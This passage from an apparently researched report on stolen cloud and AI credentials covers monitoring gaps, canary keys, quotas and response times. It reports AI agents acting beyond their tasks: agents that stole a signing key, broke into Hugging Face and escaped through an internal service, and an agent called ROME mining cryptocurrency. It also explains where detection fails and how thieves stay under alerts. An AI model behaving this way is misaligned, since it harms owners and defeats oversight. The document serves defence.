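Requiring human approval can also limit dangerous actions. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading, much as some users approve a thief's login after repeated phone notifications. Approval is more useful when it is required only for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as creating an administrator. The person approving also needs to see what the action would do.

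The evidence that narrow permissions reduce harm comes mainly from comparing real incidents, such as the attacks through two worker identities at Hugging Face, or the thefts of a restricted token at Datadog and a powerful one at Trivy. The intruders got much further with broader permissions, but the attacks weren't identical. A better test would run the same agents on copies of the same network, some with broad permissions and some with narrow ones, and compare how far they got.

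### Stolen signing keys

Limiting what each token can do no longer works if a thief steals the key that signs the tokens. The thief can then write a token with any claims the receiving service accepts, such as a trusted branch or an administrator's identity. The agents that stole Artifactory's signing key at OpenAI could produce valid administrator tokens. Shorter expiry would not have helped, because they could sign a new token whenever one expired.

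Limits that the receiving service checks itself can still contain the damage from a stolen signing key. If someone forged a GitHub identity for the website job, AWS would accept it but would give the forger only the role's permission to write to one bucket. If a token itself states what its holder may do, someone who steals the signing key can choose those permissions. Owners can also keep a signing key in a device or service that signs requests without releasing the key. An intruder might misuse it, but only until the owner shut them out.

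### The cost of narrow permissions

Narrow permissions take engineering time to set up. Developers often don't know exactly which permissions a program needs, so they grant a few, run it, read the error and grant another. A job that runs once a year may fail months later because nobody remembered to include its permissions. Aqua's powerful token appeared in at least 33 workflows, and replacing it with narrow credentials would have required working out what each workflow did. NIST accepts that a permanent key is often the fastest way to get an agent working.

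Organisation-wide denials are easier to start with than permissions tailored to each program. A company that never uses GPU machines can block them in every account with one policy. It can then spend its time on the few identities that can create roles or read many secrets. Activity logs show which permissions a program has used, but not which ones it will need next year.

Safer defaults require even less work from developers, but many of them, including GitHub's read-only tokens and permanent IDs, don't automatically apply to older projects. Updating those projects can also break them. If a company renames a repository, its identity tokens switch to the new format, and the next deployment will fail if it uses a role tied to the old subject, until somebody changes the role's trust policy.

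## Detecting stolen credentials and hijacked computing

Even with narrow permissions, a stolen credential gives the thief whatever access its owner needed. In the METR theft, ordinary access to public models was worth about $600,000. To limit such a loss, the owner has to notice the misuse and stop it. The signals of misuse differ in what they cover, how late they arrive and how often harmless work triggers them.

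### Cloud activity logs

AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records who made a request to the account, when, and from which address. It is most useful when a thief changes something, for instance by creating a user or starting machines. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026), Mandiant advises companies to begin by watching for changes to their AI accounts and services. An alert for newly activated AI models would rarely be wrong at a company that uses none, but a company whose teams try new models every week would soon ignore it.

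The cloud audit log doesn't show what programs do inside a machine, so a cryptocurrency miner installed on an existing server may leave no entry. It also doesn't record who read the files in a storage bucket unless the customer has turned on that logging. When an attacker steers an agent, or the agent acts unprompted, its entries look normal until it does something unusual with its owner's credential.

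CloudTrail entries take a few minutes to arrive. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average of about five minutes, without a guarantee. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured an average of about two and a half minutes in the accounts of his company, Tracebit, which sells decoys for detecting intruders. About 99 per cent of entries arrived within slightly more than five minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours. AWS groups its data centres into geographical regions, and in Tracebit's quietest region nearly every entry took the full five minutes. A company can block the regions it doesn't use, which also leaves a thief fewer places to start machines unnoticed.

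### Why stolen model calls look like normal use

Few companies have any reason to mine cryptocurrency, so any sign of mining is suspicious. Model calls made with stolen credentials, however, have the same format and destination as the customer's own, so only the sender, the volume or the text might look unusual.

AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that each entry in a model-call log records the identity that made the call, the model, and the number of tokens (the pieces of text by which providers usually charge). An entry can also contain the prompt and the answer. The customer can add up the tokens for each identity, which makes it easy to spot a website program that suddenly uses 20 times its normal amount. The same increase is much harder to see if ten programs share one identity.

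AWS leaves this log off by default, and customers have to set it up in each region. Even then, it covers only calls made through one of the service's entry points, so an empty log doesn't prove that nobody used the models. Stored prompts are also sensitive text that a company has to protect, which may be why some companies don't log them.

An alarm based on volume will miss a thief who is only testing a key. Help Net Security describes a group that checked keys from public repositories with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. An alarm for an unfamiliar sender or a model the company has never used could catch such a test, but it would also go off when a developer tried something new.

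If intruders install their own model on a victim's machines, no call reaches a provider and the model-call log stays empty, so the owner has to look at the machines and the network. Google suspects the espionage group UNC6508 did this. Ticong adds that the group had previously kept access to some research networks for more than a year.

### GPU use, outbound traffic and build runners

A GPU that is usually idle at night but becomes busy at 3 a.m. could be mining cryptocurrency, running a researcher's overnight job, retrying a failed job or serving customers in another time zone. Where workloads vary this much, an alarm based on use alone will mostly flag legitimate work. Low reported use doesn't rule out hijacking either, since Ray's dashboard showed hijacked GPUs as idle.

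A better check is to compare the busy GPUs with the list of submitted jobs. If eight GPUs are working and the scheduler has assigned jobs to only six, someone should investigate the other two. This check would not catch a miner that an agent starts inside its own approved job, because the scheduler would list that job as legitimate.

ROME's developers noticed its mining when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged outbound connections from the training servers. Traffic records work well for detecting mining because a miner usually has to contact a coordinating server. They are much less useful against a thief who sends data to a service that the company also uses, as the nx malware did when it uploaded secrets to GitHub. Thieves can also use misleading addresses. Help Net Security reports that one thief registered an address resembling that of one of the victim's internal machines, then used it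 to pass the company's model access to a resale service called newapi.pro.

A monitor on a build runner can record which programs a job starts, which files it opens and where it connects. A job that searches another program's memory is highly suspicious, and a monitor might have caught the searches at Trivy and TanStack. But build jobs routinely install new packages and contact new addresses, so many unusual events are harmless. The monitor also has to send its records elsewhere as it works, because GitHub discards its own runners after each job and malicious code may tamper with records kept on the runner.

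### One malicious job among 100,000

Suppose a large company runs 100,000 build jobs a day and one of them is malicious. Its detector always catches the malicious job and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others. This sounds accurate, but the number of false alarms each day is

99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100

The security team receives about 101 alerts a day, of which one is real. If each takes 20 minutes to check, the day's alerts take almost 34 hours of work. People will start to skim the alerts, and the real one looks much like the rest. If only one job a month were malicious, there would be about 3,000 false alerts for each real one.

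The company has to reduce false alarms, since the detector already catches every attack. It could, for instance, require two detectors to flag a job before raising an alarm. If the second detector also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless jobs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, both would flag about one harmless job in a million, or roughly one every ten days.

Real signals are seldom so independent. A new version of a popular package can change the programs a job runs and the addresses it contacts, setting off both detectors in hundreds of jobs at once. Requiring two signals also lets more attacks through. If each detector independently caught 80 per cent of attacks, only 64 per cent of attacks would set off both.

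Someone also has to act on a correct alert. Two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's responders let a test run continue after an alert.

### The mining campaign that GuardDuty detected

GuardDuty is AWS's service for detecting threats in customers' accounts. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes how it found the campaign that began on 2 November 2025, in which miners were running within ten minutes of the first access. The intruders used valid credentials with nearly full administrator rights. AWS describes their tools as scripts and doesn't mention an AI agent.

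Use of the credentials from an unfamiliar network and location triggered GuardDuty's anomaly detection. The intruders checked the account's quotas, then made repeated trial requests, which test whether AWS would allow a launch without starting anything. AWS suggests that companies that rarely make such requests treat them as an early warning, since they come before the expensive part of the attack.

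The intruders then began mining. In some attacks they created more than 50 container clusters. They also created 14 groups of ordinary and GPU machines, each set to start with 20 machines and grow to as many as 999, for a possible total of nearly 14,000. When they reached the quota for such groups, they started more machines directly until they had used up the rest of the account's allowance. The quotas therefore largely determined how much each victim could lose.

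GuardDuty had evidence that the machines had contacted known mining addresses and that the credentials were being used unusually. A newer feature could combine such signals into a single critical alert about a multi-step attack. Combining signals can reduce false alarms, as using two detectors does. To detect attacks on containers, the customer also has to turn on monitoring of the programs running inside them.

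AWS calls this detection "highly effective", but gives few figures to judge it by. It doesn't say how many accounts the intruders entered, how soon each owner received an alert, or how many similar alerts were false. AWS says its engineers first identified the campaign when they noticed the same techniques in several customers' accounts. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection now supports Amazon EC2 and Amazon ECS* (2025) announced the combined alert on 2 December, a month after the campaign began, so the first victims probably had only the separate warnings. The container image the intruders used had over 100,000 downloads, but one account could download it many times, so the figure doesn't show how many victims there were.

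Detecting the attack did not end it. The intruders had switched on a setting that protects machines against accidental deletion, and automatic clean-up can fail unless it first turns this setting off. They also left a function that anyone could call over the internet and a new user with permission to send email, probably for phishing. Deleting only the miners and the stolen key would not have removed either.

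### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a fake key that is left where a thief would find it and raises an alert when somebody uses it. No legitimate task requires the key, so false alarms are rare, although a curious developer or the company's own security scanner might still set one off. Canaries work against all three kinds of agent. An unprompted agent that finds and tries one has gone beyond its task, and its owner would want to know.

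In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) tested this with a small group of honeypots. The decoy machines offered configuration files containing temporary AWS credentials. Each credential belonged to a valid AWS role whose policy denied every action, so a thief could run up no charges. When someone tried a credential, Tracebit's service reported the source address and the attempted action.

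Over six days in late August and early September 2026, six machines rented from Google Cloud took 53 credentials, according to the article's summary (52 in the text). All six apparently ran the same script, which impersonated the web crawlers of well-known AI companies and requested the files where AI tools keep their keys. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 credentials. Within ten seconds it began trying to use Amazon's cheapest text model, but AWS refused all 19 calls. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took one credential and tried the same model ten seconds later.

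The article documents the ten-second delay only for these two runs, not for all 53 credentials. Its other totals are also unreliable, since it counts 25 refused calls but describes a burst of 34 from a second thief. Entro Labs' earlier test, in which strangers took 17 minutes on average to try leaked keys, isn't directly comparable. Entro left its keys on public websites, where thieves first had to find them, whereas these machines were already downloading files from the decoys. The study therefore doesn't show that thieves have become 100 times faster, but it does show that replacing keys every night would be far too slow.

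hrbrmstr argues that an alert can arrive before such a thief has finished. That depends on how the alert travels. If it waits for AWS's activity log, it will arrive a few minutes later by Cox's measurements, and a short burst of calls will be over. The thief gains nothing from the canary in that time, but may have taken real keys from the same machine. The owner should therefore treat the alert as a sign that every credential on the machine is stolen.

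A canary does not detect a thief who never tries to use it. Someone who steals a pipeline's temporary credential directly from memory may not look at the file that contains the canary, and a thief who asks an agent to use the agent's own access needs no other key. A company should therefore put canaries where thieves are known to search, such as developers' computers, build runners and backups.

### The cost of delay

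The loss from a theft is roughly the hourly cost times the hours before someone stops it. The nearly $1 million in charges from Jet Night's supplier works out to about $125,000 an hour if it all built up within eight hours, which is uncertain. METR's loss of about $600,000 over three weeks works out to about $1,200 an hour.

| Time before the owner stops it | Fast theft | Slow theft |
|---|---|---|
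| 15 minutes | $31,000 | $300 |
| 1 hour | $125,000 | $1,200 |
| 8 hours | $1 million | $9,500 |
| 1 day | $3 million, if it continued | $29,000 |
| 3 weeks | | $600,000 |

Revoking the key within 15 minutes would have prevented about 97 per cent of the fast loss. If the activity log arrives after five minutes, ten minutes remain to decide and act. Software could respond in that time, but a person asleep at home probably could not.

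Spending alerts are much slower. AWS updates the figures behind its budget alerts up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. A theft as fast as Jet Night's could be over before the first update. AWS also warns that alerts can lag behind charges, so a budget alert should not be the only defence against such a theft.

A spending alert would arrive in time to limit the slow theft, but the thief might spend too little each day to trigger it. METR spent about $400,000 in credits on a single investigation, so an alert threshold of $50,000 a day for the whole organisation might seem reasonable, and the thief's $29,000 a day would stay below it.

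Spending alerts can limit a small company's losses from a stolen key. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* relays the account of a three-person team in Mexico that normally spent $180 a month on Google's models. In February, somebody stole the team's key and ran up about $82,000 in charges in two days, or roughly $1,700 an hour. At that rate, spending would have passed a $50 daily alert threshold in under two minutes. Even if the alert had taken 12 hours to arrive, a prompt response would have kept the loss to about $20,000.

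### Quotas, network limits and automatic revocation

An alert only reports spending, while a hard quota makes the provider refuse further requests. The thief who supplied Jet Night made about 62,500 model calls an hour. With a quota of 5,000 calls an hour, the same kind of use would have cost about $10,000 an hour instead of $125,000 until someone noticed.

A quota offers no protection if the thief can raise it, and the intruder in ITmedia's Google Cloud case applied for a larger one. Permission to request an increase should therefore belong to a separate identity that programs cannot use. The quota also has to cover the whole account. TechRadar reports that one thief got around limits by continually creating new service accounts.

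A hard quota can block legitimate surges in demand as well as theft. If a shop's chatbot suddenly attracts ten times as many customers, the quota turns most of them away. The company can reduce this risk by setting a separate limit for each project, with an early warning at, for example, half the limit. Limits on experimental projects can be strict because little depends on them.

Limiting outbound connections to approved addresses would have stopped ROME's mining, and it works however convincingly an agent justifies a connection. It also makes builds fail whenever a package comes from a new source. Developers who hit this problem every week will ask for wider exceptions, and a thief can use each exception too. An internal store of approved packages reduces the need for exceptions, although OpenAI's agents escaped through such a service. An intruder with enough access can also change the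 rules. The intruder in ITmedia's account did this to make the AI services they had installed reachable from the internet.

Google Cloud advises organisations to adopt more automatic defences. The fastest of these is software that revokes a credential as soon as an alert arrives. The harm from a false alarm depends mainly on what uses the credential. In the example with 100,000 build jobs, automatic revocation would wrongly stop about 100 jobs a day, most of which could run again. But if the company used one credential for all its production servers, a single false alarm could take its whole service offline. This risk makes owners slower to revoke a shared credential in the minutes when delay does the most harm.

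The response can depend on how reliable the signal is and how easily the owner can undo the action. A canary alert rarely has an innocent cause, so it makes sense to isolate the affected machine immediately. If the signal is unusual GPU use, the owner could block new machines but leave the running ones alone until a person has looked. This would limit the growth of a mining operation without destroying a researcher's training run. Owners should also test revocation in advance, because temporary credentials already issued from a role can keep working after the original key is revoked.

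When METR learned in May 2026 that attackers were targeting it, it turned off nearly all its public services and staff access to sensitive data while it assessed the attack. A research organisation can survive that for a few days, but a hospital or online shop might not. Despite the shutdown, METR missed a flaw in a database service that it later restored, and an outside researcher found the flaw.

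### What cloud providers can do

A provider can compare activity across all its customers, which no customer can do alone. A company can learn little from one unusual login, but the same sequence of actions in 50 accounts suggests a campaign, which is how AWS recognised the one in November. Providers can also search public code for keys they issued and restrict any they find. That protection works only if the provider acts quickly and covers the services thieves want. AWS was slow to restrict the key that Permiso leaked in 2024, and its restrictions didn't cover Bedrock.

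Safer defaults could prevent some of the largest bills. For example, a provider could give newly activated AI services a low spending limit and require the account owner to pass a second login check before raising it. In several of Mandiant's cases the AI services were off when the intruders arrived, so these defaults would have delayed them before they could spend much. The delay would also affect new customers who want to start at once, which gives providers a commercial reason to avoid such defaults.

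Identity checks on new customers make it harder for criminals to create hundreds of accounts for free credits or to rent servers under false names. The checks do little against a stolen credential, because the account belongs to a genuine customer who has already passed them. Repeating the check before a risky change, such as a large GPU request, would be more relevant. AI companies also watch for signs of abuse, according to LB.ua, but blocking an account has less effect because the sellers guarantee replacements.

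In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train certain large AI models. The proposal had not become a binding rule by the start of 2025. Even if it had, it would probably have done little for victims of LLMjacking, for the same reason that other checks on new customers do little for them.

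Using someone else's credential without permission is a crime in many countries, for instance under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act. A thief who directs an agent is in much the same legal position as one who types the commands. These laws are harder to apply when an agent acts unprompted, because they generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and a developer who neither wanted nor expected a break-in may lack the necessary intent. The victim may still be able to sue for negligence, but courts have had few chances to decide how much care an agent's developer owes to strangers.

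Who pays the bill usually depends on the customer's contract with the provider. AWS divides responsibility for security between itself and its customers, and it considers the November campaign part of the customers' share because the intruders used valid credentials. Providers can choose to reduce a fraudulent bill, but customers can't count on it. In the Reddit post that Maruccia cites, the Mexican team said Google had not offered to adjust their bill.
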